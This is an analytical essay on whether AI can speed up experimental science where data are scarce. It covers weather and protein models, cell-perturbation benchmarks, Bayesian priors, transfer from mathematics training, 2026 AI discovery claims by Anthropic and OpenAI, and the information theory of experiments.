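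GraphCast takes two successive snapshots of the weather and predicts the next. Each prediction becomes an input for the following step, and 40 steps give a ten-day forecast. GraphCast beat the Centre's main physical model on about 90% of 1,380 comparisons, which covered different quantities, heights and forecast lengths. Du notes that a forecast took less than a minute on one chip, compared with hours on a supercomputer. The Centre has run a learned model of its own alongside the physical one since February 2025.

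GraphCast replaced the forecasting calculation but still needs observations. It learned from an archive that relied heavily on physical modelling, as Du points out, and each of its forecasts starts from a snapshot of the weather that a physical model helps build from that day's readings. Without satellites and weather stations, its forecasts would be useless within a couple of weeks. Forecasters also have a great advantage over drug researchers, because they learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right.

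Even so, 39 years contain few examples of the most extreme weather. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed every strong hurricane (Category 3 to 5) from the training data of a similar model. The model then seriously underestimated Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, because it couldn't extrapolate beyond the storms it had seen. Physical models have less of this problem because they use the same equations for mild and violent storms. But when the researchers removed strong storms from only one part of the ocean, the model could still forecast them there, using what it had learned from storms elsewhere.

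### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes partly from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists founded in 1971 with seven structures and had expanded to about 150,000 by the time DeepMind needed it. At around $100,000 per structure, a figure the archive's managers have used, measuring them all would have cost about $15 billion.

The other archive held protein sequences from many species, which are much cheaper to obtain because machines can read them from DNA. These sequences contain clues about a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to compensate, so a pair that changes together in hundreds of species is probably in contact. AlphaFold 2 combines these clues with what it learned from measured structures, and becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

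Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give researchers the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions of the proteins' backbones were typically within about 1 ångström of the measured structure, less than the width of an atom. The next best entry was typically off by 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own predictions. DeepMind first trained a network on measured protein structures and used it to predict about 350,000 structures that nobody had measured. The network estimated its confidence in each part of each prediction. DeepMind kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on about three-quarters predictions and one-quarter measurements. The new network was somewhat more accurate than one trained on the measurements alone. Training on predictions didn't cause model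 collapse, probably because DeepMind did it only once, kept measured structures in the mixture, and had trained the confidence estimates on measured structures too.

A better-designed model might now manage with a smaller archive. When Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open program called OpenFold, they found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training data, were enough to reach nearly the same accuracy early in training. But DeepMind first had to discover the design, and it had the whole archive available for training and testing.

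AlphaFold has replaced some experiments and made many others easier. DeepMind has published predictions for over 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could have measured. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared confident predictions with the raw data from X-ray experiments and recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. They typically differed from measured structures by about 1 ångström, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.6. Laboratories still measure structures when details matter, though they now often start from AlphaFold's prediction, which can save months.

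AlphaFold also leaves important questions open. When DeepMind applied it to human proteins, it gave confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one shape for a protein, although many proteins switch between several as they work. DeepMind also warns that nobody has validated it for predicting the effects of mutations. In sickle-cell disease, for instance, one changed amino acid makes haemoglobin molecules stick together but hardly changes the shape of each molecule. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules, but a drug that fits its target may still damage the liver. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) give AlphaFold as an example of AI's large effect on one stage of discovery, and warn that slow stages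 such as clinical trials could hold back the rest for a long time.

### Cells

A human cell contains billions of protein molecules, and biologists don't have a full list of which ones affect which others. Du contrasts this with a gas, where temperature and pressure are enough to predict what will happen because it doesn't matter which molecule is where. In a cell the identities of the molecules matter, and nobody has found a similarly short list of variables that predicts what the cell will do.

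Researchers have trained networks on the activity of genes in millions of individual cells, hoping the networks would learn to predict the effects of switching a gene on or off. Drug developers want such predictions because many drugs work by blocking the product of a single gene. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) tested seven of these networks.

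In one test, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells. Biologists had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together, then measured the activity of about 19,000 genes. The seven networks were trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared them with a rule that multiplies the two separate effects. If boosting one gene doubles the activity of a third gene, and boosting another triples it, the rule predicts that boosting both will multiply it by six. The rule uses no data from pairs, but it beat all seven networks by a substantial margin.

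The rule can't predict cases where two genes together do something that their separate effects don't suggest. About 5,000 of the 124,000 possible cases were of this kind, and they are arguably what biologists most want to know about. None of the networks found them any better than a baseline that assumes boosting two genes changes nothing.

In another test, the networks had to predict the effects of changing genes that hadn't been changed in their training data. None did consistently better than predicting the average effect of all the other changes. The best method was a simple linear model that used results from similar experiments on a different type of cell. Several of the networks had been trained on huge collections of undisturbed cells, but this gave little advantage. It seems that observing undisturbed cells, even in huge numbers, doesn't teach a network what happens when a gene is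 changed.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three leading methods across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the best networks. One reason is that cells often respond to very different disturbances in partly the same way, as if to general stress, so a method can score well by predicting the average response.

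The scoring may therefore be partly to blame. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that networks do better than baselines on some newer measures, and says "the jury is still out". Results from 2026 haven't settled the question. In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* compared four networks with a simple statistical correction on a slightly different task, which was to use the responses of some groups of cells to a stimulus to predict how another group would respond. Across four datasets, the correction did as well as the networks or better.

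The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to provide a fairer test with its Virtual Cell Challenge. It reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in about 300,000 human stem cells. In June 2025, it gave contestants the results for 150 of the genes and offered a first prize of $100,000 for the best predictions of the results for 100 of the others. More than a thousand teams took part. During the contest, some found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions without making them more realistic. This is Goodhart's law again, and it makes the final ranking hard to interpret. It also shows that biologists haven't yet agreed on what counts as a good prediction of a cell's behaviour, whereas weather forecasters can compare predicted temperatures with measured ones.

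So far, these general models of cells haven't replaced experiments, and it isn't clear that they have reduced them much. A narrower kind of simulator has done better because people already knew the rules for the part of the cell it models. Physiologists have studied the electrical currents in heart muscle cells for decades and can describe them with equations. In 2017, Elisa Passini and colleagues at Oxford used such equations to predict which of 62 drugs cause dangerous heart rhythms. Their predictions were 89% accurate, compared with about 75% for animal experiments. They still needed laboratory measurements of how each drug affects several of the currents, but these are much cheaper than a clinical trial. A simulator of this kind might have warned doctors about the heart drugs of the 1980s.

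### Building archives on purpose

People spent about half a century building the archives of weather and protein data, for other purposes. If AI could succeed only where such an archive already existed, it would fail in most of science. Optimists reply that people can now build new archives deliberately and much faster, because everyone knows how useful they are.

Researchers produced OMol25's 140 million calculations specifically as training data, instead of waiting for chemists to accumulate them in the course of other work. Luise and colleagues did the same with their more accurate calculations, which they compare to ImageNet, the labelled collection of photographs that helped to start the current era of AI. Biologists are also building datasets in the laboratory. In 2025, Tahoe Therapeutics released Tahoe-100M, which records how 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines responded to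 about 380 drugs, most of them at several doses. The Arc Institute trained a model called State partly on these data and reported that it beat simple baselines. Earlier claims of this kind have often failed, so independent tests will have to confirm the result.

Du is less confident, and suspects that biologists don't yet know what data they should collect. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' results at least partly answer this, since they favor archives of deliberately disturbed cells, like Tahoe-100M.

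However, no archive of this kind can be complete. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. With 1,000 cells for each pair, as in Arc's experiment, a complete survey of one cell type would need 200 billion cells, 2,000 times as many as Tahoe-100M. A model therefore has to learn enough from a small sample of the pairs to predict the others. This may be easier than it sounds, because only about 4% of the possible surprises occurred in the leukaemia cells. A modest archive might be enough if surprises follow a few general patterns, but biologists will have to find them one by one if each is a separate accident of evolution.

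Building an archive of whole people is harder still. The UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. In 2025, a team led from Cambridge and Heidelberg published Delphi-2M, which learned from about 400,000 of these volunteers to forecast a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases. It also worked reasonably well on 1.9 million people in Denmark without further training. But Delphi-2M forecasts what will probably happen to people under existing medical care. Like the data from undisturbed cells, the Biobank contains no information on the effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

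Computers can produce a dataset of calculations as fast as someone will pay for them, and laboratories can produce a dataset on cells in months. A dataset on patients' survival takes years to collect, and it covers only the drugs that people chose to test at the start.

### What result would shift the argument

The decisive test for a cell model would use a cell type missing from its training data. Researchers would record the model's predictions for several hundred pairs of genes before doing the experiment. To pass, the model would have to predict the results better than the simple rule of combining each gene's separate effects, and identify most of the pairs that don't follow that rule. The researchers should also repeat the experiment several times, so they could express the model's accuracy as a number of real experiments, like the 100 patients in the opening example. A model that predicted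 as well as one real run would be useful for choosing what to test. If it matched the average of ten runs, most laboratories would stop running the experiment except to check the model.

Even a perfect simulation of a cell would leave out the rest of the body. A laboratory mouse has a whole living body, including a liver and an immune system, and is an exact model of mouse biology. Yet Du reports that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in people. Those failures have several causes, including badly designed animal studies, but they suggest that a simulator could be right about much of biology and still be wrong about patients.

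In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator in place of animal trials of automatic insulin pumps, so researchers could go straight from the computer to small trials in people. The whole-body simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, predicts how meals and insulin change blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. But physiologists had studied the biological system in detail for decades, and its main input and output, insulin and blood sugar, are easy to measure, so this case doesn't show whether anyone could simulate a disease whose causes are unknown.

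A convincing test of a simulator would use drugs that work in ways no approved drug does. Suppose 200 such drugs are about to enter mid-stage trials, and 60 will succeed. The simulator's developers seal their predictions before the trials begin. If the 100 drugs it rates highest include 50 of the 60 successes, companies that tested only those 100 would need two trials per success instead of 3.3. The simulator would also have to predict success better than simple rules, such as choosing drugs whose targets are linked to the disease by human genetic evidence. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that such drugs are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without that evidence, which anyone can look up without a simulator.

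Success on that scale would be strong evidence that machines can make much of their own data even in medicine, and would considerably weaken the case for a cap. But if laboratories collected a hundred times as much data on disturbed cells and the best networks still did no better than averages, it would be much harder to argue that more data of the same kind will eventually be enough.

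## Whether skill learned elsewhere carries over to experimental science

Researchers need fewer patients if they have a good simulator or know a lot before the trial begins. A doctor who understands how the liver works needs fewer test results to make sense of a new liver disease than someone who has to learn about livers at the same time. An AI might likewise make up for scarce data in one field with knowledge and habits of reasoning from fields where data are plentiful. Reed doubts this would be enough, because he thinks skill comes mostly from practice at the task itself.

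### How much evidence a good guess saves

A prior is the probability a researcher gives a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule shows how a result should change it, and is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Suppose a protein causes a disease, but nobody knows this yet. Researchers have an experiment that comes out positive 75% of the time if the protein is the cause and 25% of the time if it isn't. Each positive result therefore triples the odds that the protein is the cause, and each negative result divides them by three. The researchers will accept the hypothesis once they are 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1.

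| Who is judging | Starting probability | Lead of positive over negative results needed | Experiments needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that knows similar proteins cause related diseases | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| A newcomer with 100 equally likely suspects | 1% | 7 | 14 |
| An AI whose training texts all blame another protein | 0.01% | 12 | 24 |

If each experiment takes a month, the well-informed AI needs half a year, the newcomer over a year and the misinformed AI two years. A confident wrong prior is thus worse than ignorance, although the delay grows slowly, since making the starting odds three times worse adds only about two experiments. The greater danger is that an AI that began 95% sure of the wrong protein would, by the same rule, accept it without running any experiments.

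Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give a historical example of a confident but wrong prior. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible for a crystal. Many of them were hostile to the finding for years, but it won him a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern. They may be right, but many human experts dismissed it too, so the example gives no reason to think AI would be slower than the profession to accept such a result.

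### What practice in mathematics teaches a model

Reasoning models learn to reason mostly by solving problems in mathematics and code. If this training teaches general habits, such as looking for a counterexample, the models should also improve in other fields.

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most had improved at mathematics without improving much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. A copy trained to imitate worked solutions lost some general abilities, while a copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks. Whether skill carries over therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the subject.

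In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared more fields, using 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, code and science questions even when the reinforcement learning used problems from a different area. They improved much at logic puzzles, tables and simulation tasks only when it used problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pre-training had covered mathematics, code and science much more heavily.

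That would be a problem for sciences where data are scarce. If only six laboratories work on a type of cell, pre-training can't have included much about it, so practice on other subjects may not help much with it. However, the largest model in the study had 32 billion weights, and larger models may carry over more of what they learn.

It is also hard to tell whether practice gives a model a new skill or brings out one it already had. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that a small model trained only on a three-card version of poker improved by 8.6% at mathematics. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding one model's answers at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill it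 needed. Some other model families gained little from random rewards.

Bisht and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026). Training models on questions generated with a physics simulator raised the models' scores on International Physics Olympiad problems by 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulator and the Olympiad use the same laws of mechanics, so the skill only had to carry over to a closely related task. The simple model that did best in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests also benefited from transfer between similar settings, since it used data from another type of cell.

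### Predicting the results of experiments

A more direct way to measure an AI's prior is to describe an experiment and ask what happened. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published BrainBench, which tests this in neuroscience. Experts rewrote 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* to change the result, for example so that activity in a brain region fell instead of rising. Shown both versions, language models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 human experts who took the test.

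A model could do well on BrainBench because the papers were in its training data. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared how predictable each abstract was to the model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text the model has memorised, like the Gettysburg Address, is far more predictable to the model than one would expect from how far it compresses. They found no sign of memorisation in the BrainBench abstracts.

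But recognising a real result is easier than predicting one, and a false abstract written by a person may read slightly less naturally than the original. In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues trained small models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed, and these models still beat the experts. Such training seems more likely to teach a model which findings tend to appear together in the literature than how to reason about brains. That knowledge can still be a useful prior, as long as the new experiment resembles the old ones.

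In later tests, models produced the prediction themselves. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on more than 100,000 Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. However, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about what Americans think of politics and one another, so this result is a poor guide to how well it would predict chemistry experiments. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the better of two AI research ideas. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for experts.

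Natural science has turned out to be much harder. *SciPredict* (2026) used 405 questions drawn from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. The best models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but the experts were much better at judging when their own answers were reliable. They were right about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they considered impossible to answer without the experiment. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so a laboratory relying on them would still have to run every experiment, whereas it could skip some on the experts' advice.

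Testing AI on recent experiments is the most common protection against leaked answers, but it isn't complete. Many papers appear as preprints a year before the journal publishes them, and earlier work can contain hints even if it doesn't give the full answer. In 2025, Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years working this out and hadn't yet published the answer. *New Scientist* then pointed out that the system had been given an earlier paper by the same group that contained a large part of the answer. Sealing the predictions before anyone runs the experiment would rule out a leaked answer, but someone would still have to check the older literature for hints.

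### Whole research projects

Predicting one result is only a small part of research. Zhangde Song and colleagues (2025) tested more of it with a benchmark called SDE (Scientific Discovery Evaluation). Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials and physics chose real projects and broke them into 43 typical situations, with 1,125 questions. The best models got roughly 60% to 75% of the questions right, depending on the field. GPT-5, one of the models tested, scored about 86% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, so exam results made the models look better prepared for research than they were.

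Song and colleagues also had models carry out whole projects, in which they proposed hypotheses, tested them by computer and revised them. Models sometimes did well on projects even though they had answered the related questions badly. Unlike a question, a project gives a model feedback on its mistakes, so a mediocre prior matters less when tests are easy to run.

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on instructions. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours preparing 60 projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to medicine. AI agents did each project several times with different amounts of help. In one project, they had to predict how a system would change over time. With full help, they got the equation and the steps for solving it. With less help, they were told only what kind of equation and method to use. With the least help, they got only the measurements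 and the goal.

| What the agent received | Average score of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal and data, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average system's score by about 22 points, and also removing the name of the method lowered it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems' main problem is turning a method into a working procedure, which is the part of research that papers describe worst.

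Zhou and colleagues see the results as evidence that AI is far from doing research on its own. But their main results compare AI systems only with one another, and a human scientist would also do worse without instructions. The averages also include some much weaker models. When allowed to reason for longer, the leading system scored almost 11 points higher on the version that provided only a goal and data. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6 Astra. The projects also started from data already collected, so they couldn't test whether an agent would know which data to collect.

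### The case against autonomous AI scientists

Bisht and colleagues argue that more training of the current kind won't produce an AI that can do natural science alone, though they think today's systems are useful assistants. They make an exception for mathematics, where mistakes are quick to find. Their running example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. An AI can search for materials that conduct lithium well, because conductivity is a number. But the battery must also be practical to manufacture, and people still decide which of these problems to work on.

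Bisht and colleagues also think models need the failures and practical know-how that papers leave out. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a simple program on failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks. When it chose the conditions for making new compounds, 89% of the reactions worked, compared with 78% when experienced chemists chose. This supports Bisht and colleagues' claim that failures are valuable data, but it also shows that a laboratory can supply them just by keeping its notebooks.

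Another concern is that models all have the same ideas. Developers train models towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters may prefer what is familiar. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models about 100 papers in biology and materials science and asked for new hypotheses. On a similarity scale where identical answers score 1, ideas about the same materials paper scored 0.72 on average if they came from the same model and 0.64 if they came from different companies' models. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. But the experiment had no human comparison, and ten specialists who had just read the same paper might well suggest the same obvious next step.

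The most damaging evidence that Bisht and colleagues cite is a study by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26% of cases. In Bayesian terms, they often didn't update their priors. An agent like that wastes data even where data are plentiful, and it could waste years where each result takes a month. The choice of model affected success much more than the software around it did, so better models may fix this. Bisht and colleagues doubt that scale will be enough, and propose making agents keep an explicit record of their hypotheses, with a probability for each, and update those probabilities after every result.

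Optimists can point to AlphaFold and the crystal search GNoME as evidence that machines already make discoveries. Bisht and colleagues reply that people chose both problems, defined success and interpreted the results. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI works autonomously, but it matters less to how well AI thinks. A system that found a cure for every disease people gave it would be superhuman at the hardest part of medical research, even if it never chose a disease itself.

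They also consider the objection that human scientists are biased too. They answer that science as a whole corrects individual errors, because other people try to repeat the work and publish criticism, whereas asking a second AI may only produce the same mistake. But AI scientists could work within the same institutions. A failed laboratory test would count against an AI's hypothesis just as it would against a person's.

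### The enzyme system that Claude found

The most disputed discovery of 2026 came from a new biology laboratory at Anthropic. The company said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September, that Claude had made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. They first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

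Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a long series of repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. In the company's technical account, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long and that session records show that Claude spotted the pattern by reading the sequence directly. They argue that conventional software would have missed it because it sorts sequences by features people specify in advance.

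People did all the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic's team first reused data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA produced during a viral infection. The data showed many small RNA molecules coming from the repeats. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. They haven't shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but so far the evidence for this is mainly a resemblance to CRISPR.

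Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper had already described part of the system, namely one such enzyme and the stretch of DNA next to it. Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats in that stretch and connect them with a neighbouring gene. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Amodei as saying that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

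A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his unpublished doctoral research described "essentially the same finding," as he told CNN. He had also used Claude extensively in that research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model.

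If any of those conversations were in Claude's training data, the model may have started with a much better prior than Anthropic's scientists realised. The session records show that the agent read the DNA and noticed the repeats, but they don't rule out that a hint from training made it more likely to look there or to consider the repeats important. Anthropic could search its training data for the conversations. It could also give the same task to a model trained before Mestre's conversations, though that model might fail simply because it was weaker.

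Even if nothing leaked, the case is weak evidence of superhuman quality, because by Mestre's account a human team had found the system first. It is better evidence of speed, since Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the search. It is also some evidence against the idea that models always overlook anomalies. But DNA sequences are among the most abundant biological data, and the agents had 1.9 billion groups of related proteins to search. Data are scarce on what the system does, and people are trying to find that out in a laboratory at the usual pace.

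### Brain diseases and drugs

OpenAI's announcement on neurodegenerative disease followed a similar pattern. According to the company's description, quoted in Noahpinion, thousands of agents running on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology, divided up an atlas that shows how disrupting different genes affects the cells of the mouse brain. Each agent took one disrupted gene, analysed how the cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI estimated that the same work would have taken people months to a year.

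The agents reproduced conclusions that people had already drawn from the atlas and added new leads. Their ratings of the leads' novelty and value agreed with those of human experts who judged the leads blind. This is good evidence that the agents can work at something like an expert's level, but it can't show that they are better than experts, because if an agent saw something important that the experts failed to appreciate, its rating would count as an error.

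According to the passage Noahpinion quotes, the findings help to choose which experiments to do next, and some of them point to new leads on brain disease. Noahpinion goes further and calls the work a possible breakthrough treatment. The experiments behind the atlas confirm that disrupting a gene changes certain cells in mice, but they don't confirm the agents' explanations, let alone that a drug based on one would help a person with Alzheimer's disease.

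Anthropic also announced early results in drug discovery in the autumn. Noahpinion finds them impressive but calls these and similar announcements "very minor, preliminary efforts". In October, the company published *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins*. A binder is a protein shaped to stick to a target, in this case a poison, and perhaps block it. Laboratories can test within days or weeks whether a binder sticks, so this is one of the easier parts of drug discovery to learn by trial and error. Specialised programs were already good at designing binders. In January 2025, a team that included David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, reported that binders designed with such programs had protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins. To judge Claude's contribution, we would need to know how much better its binders are than those a competent scientist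 gets from the same programs.

An earlier case shows that a lead confirmed in the laboratory can still be far from a proven treatment. In 2025, Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, suggested treating a common cause of blindness with ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. As Robin had predicted, the drug made cells from the retina better at clearing debris. But other scientists had already suggested targeting the same molecule for this disease, and only a trial in patients can show whether ripasudil saves sight.

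### What superhuman research would look like

An AI would be superhuman in the quality of its research if it could repeatedly find important things that the best specialists had missed in the same data. Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, came close to this in medicine without using AI. In 1986, he noticed that one set of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, to thick blood, while another set reported that fish oil thins blood. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with the more common form of the disease. In 1988, he used the same approach to connect migraine with a lack of magnesium.

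Repetition is important because a system that makes enough guesses will sometimes be right. Suppose one plausible lead in twenty is true. An AI that proposes 200 leads will include about ten true ones even if it can't tell good leads from bad, while a specialist who proposes five has a 77% chance of being wrong about all of them. We should therefore compare the share of leads that experiments confirm. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public database before testing it, which would make the failures visible too.

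Anthropic has published a test, BioMysteryBench, that is close to the right comparison. The company gave Claude and a panel of experts 99 problems in analysing real biological data. The experts failed on 23, and Claude's best versions solved roughly 30% of those, or about seven, and most of the others. Anthropic was testing its own product, and whoever set each problem knew the answer. Still, this is some evidence that AI can get more out of the same data than a good panel of specialists can.

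A stricter test would use thirty unpublished datasets, some with millions of measurements and some with only a few dozen patients. The best specialists in each field would get the same files as the AI and six months to study them without its help, so that the AI couldn't win just by being faster. Each side would seal ten ranked predictions per dataset, and independent laboratories would test them all. To pass, the AI would have to be right more often than the specialists and make some important correct predictions that they had missed. If it won easily on the large datasets but lost on the small ones, it would be superhuman only where data are plentiful.

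## How much better experiments and automated laboratories can save

Suppose one of about a million compounds blocks a protein that drives a disease. If researchers can test mixtures, they should start by testing half of the compounds together in one flask. If the mixture blocks the protein, the right compound is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other half. Either way, the first test rules out about half a million candidates, and the second rules out about a quarter of a million. Twenty tests are enough to find the compound, because halving 1,048,576 candidates 20 times leaves one.

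If a million compounds are all equally likely at the start, singling out the right one takes at least about 20 yes-or-no tests on average, however intelligent the experimenter is. This is because it requires about 20 bits of information and each result provides at most one, so less informative tests have to be run more times.

| Kind of test | Information from the first test | Tests needed on average |
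|---|---|---|
| Halves the field, always right | 1 bit | 20 |
| Halves the field, wrong 11% of the time | 0.5 bits | At least 40 |
| Checks one compound, always right | 0.00002 bits | About 500,000 |

A superhuman AI could still need fewer tests than people if it knew more at the start, and this knowledge would save the most tests when each test rules out few compounds. Suppose it understood the protein well enough to rule out all but 1,000 of a million compounds. If each test reliably ruled out half of the remaining compounds, it would need about 10 tests instead of 20. If it had to check compounds one at a time, it would need about 500 tests instead of 500,000.

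An AI could also invent a better test. Some methods check many candidates at once, although half a million compounds in one flask would be too dilute and would react with one another. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a target such as a protein. In each of three rounds, the laboratory mixed about 640 to 1,450 designs with a target fixed to tiny beads, then used DNA sequencing to count the ones that stuck. A round took about ten days and produced a count for every design instead of a single yes or no.

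### Expected information gain

Statisticians can calculate in advance how much an experiment is likely to teach them. Let W be the unknown truth and Y the result of the experiment. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: 20 bits for a million equally likely compounds, one bit for a fair coin. The expected information gain is the uncertainty about W now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the result:

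H(W) − Σ p(y) H(W | y),

where the sum covers every possible result y, weighted by its probability. This is the mutual information between the truth and the result, so we can also write it as

H(Y) − Σ p(w) H(Y | w).

The second form is often easier to use. H(Y) is how uncertain the researcher is about the result, and the other term is how uncertain they would still be about it if they knew the truth. A halving test that is never wrong gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If it is wrong 11% of the time, it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Testing a single compound gives almost nothing, because the result will almost certainly be no.

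The best experiment is therefore one whose result you can't predict now but could predict if you knew the answer to the question you're studying. A coin toss is a poor experiment because knowing that answer wouldn't help you predict how the coin lands. Researchers can also divide the information they expect to gain from an experiment by its cost, since ten cheap tests may be better than one expensive one.

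But the calculation covers only the hypotheses someone has listed. If the protein doesn't drive the disease, the 20 tests will find a compound that doesn't treat it.

### Yudkowsky's alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that an ideal reasoner would need very little data. In his story, the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as today. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After about six weeks, people have received some four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. They study it for ten years before the next picture arrives, and by the third they have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam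 would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, within three frames.

Twenty bits are enough to single out one compound in a million, so four million bits is an enormous amount. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but replies, surely rightly, that people come nowhere near this limit.

Most of the bits in a picture of an apple aren't about gravity. Over a one-second drop, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by a few billionths of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam might cover a millimetre. Knowing which theory was true wouldn't help anyone predict the picture, so the expected information gain on that question is practically zero. Yudkowsky concedes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In his story, the fourth picture adds little and the fifth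 looks almost exactly as people expected.

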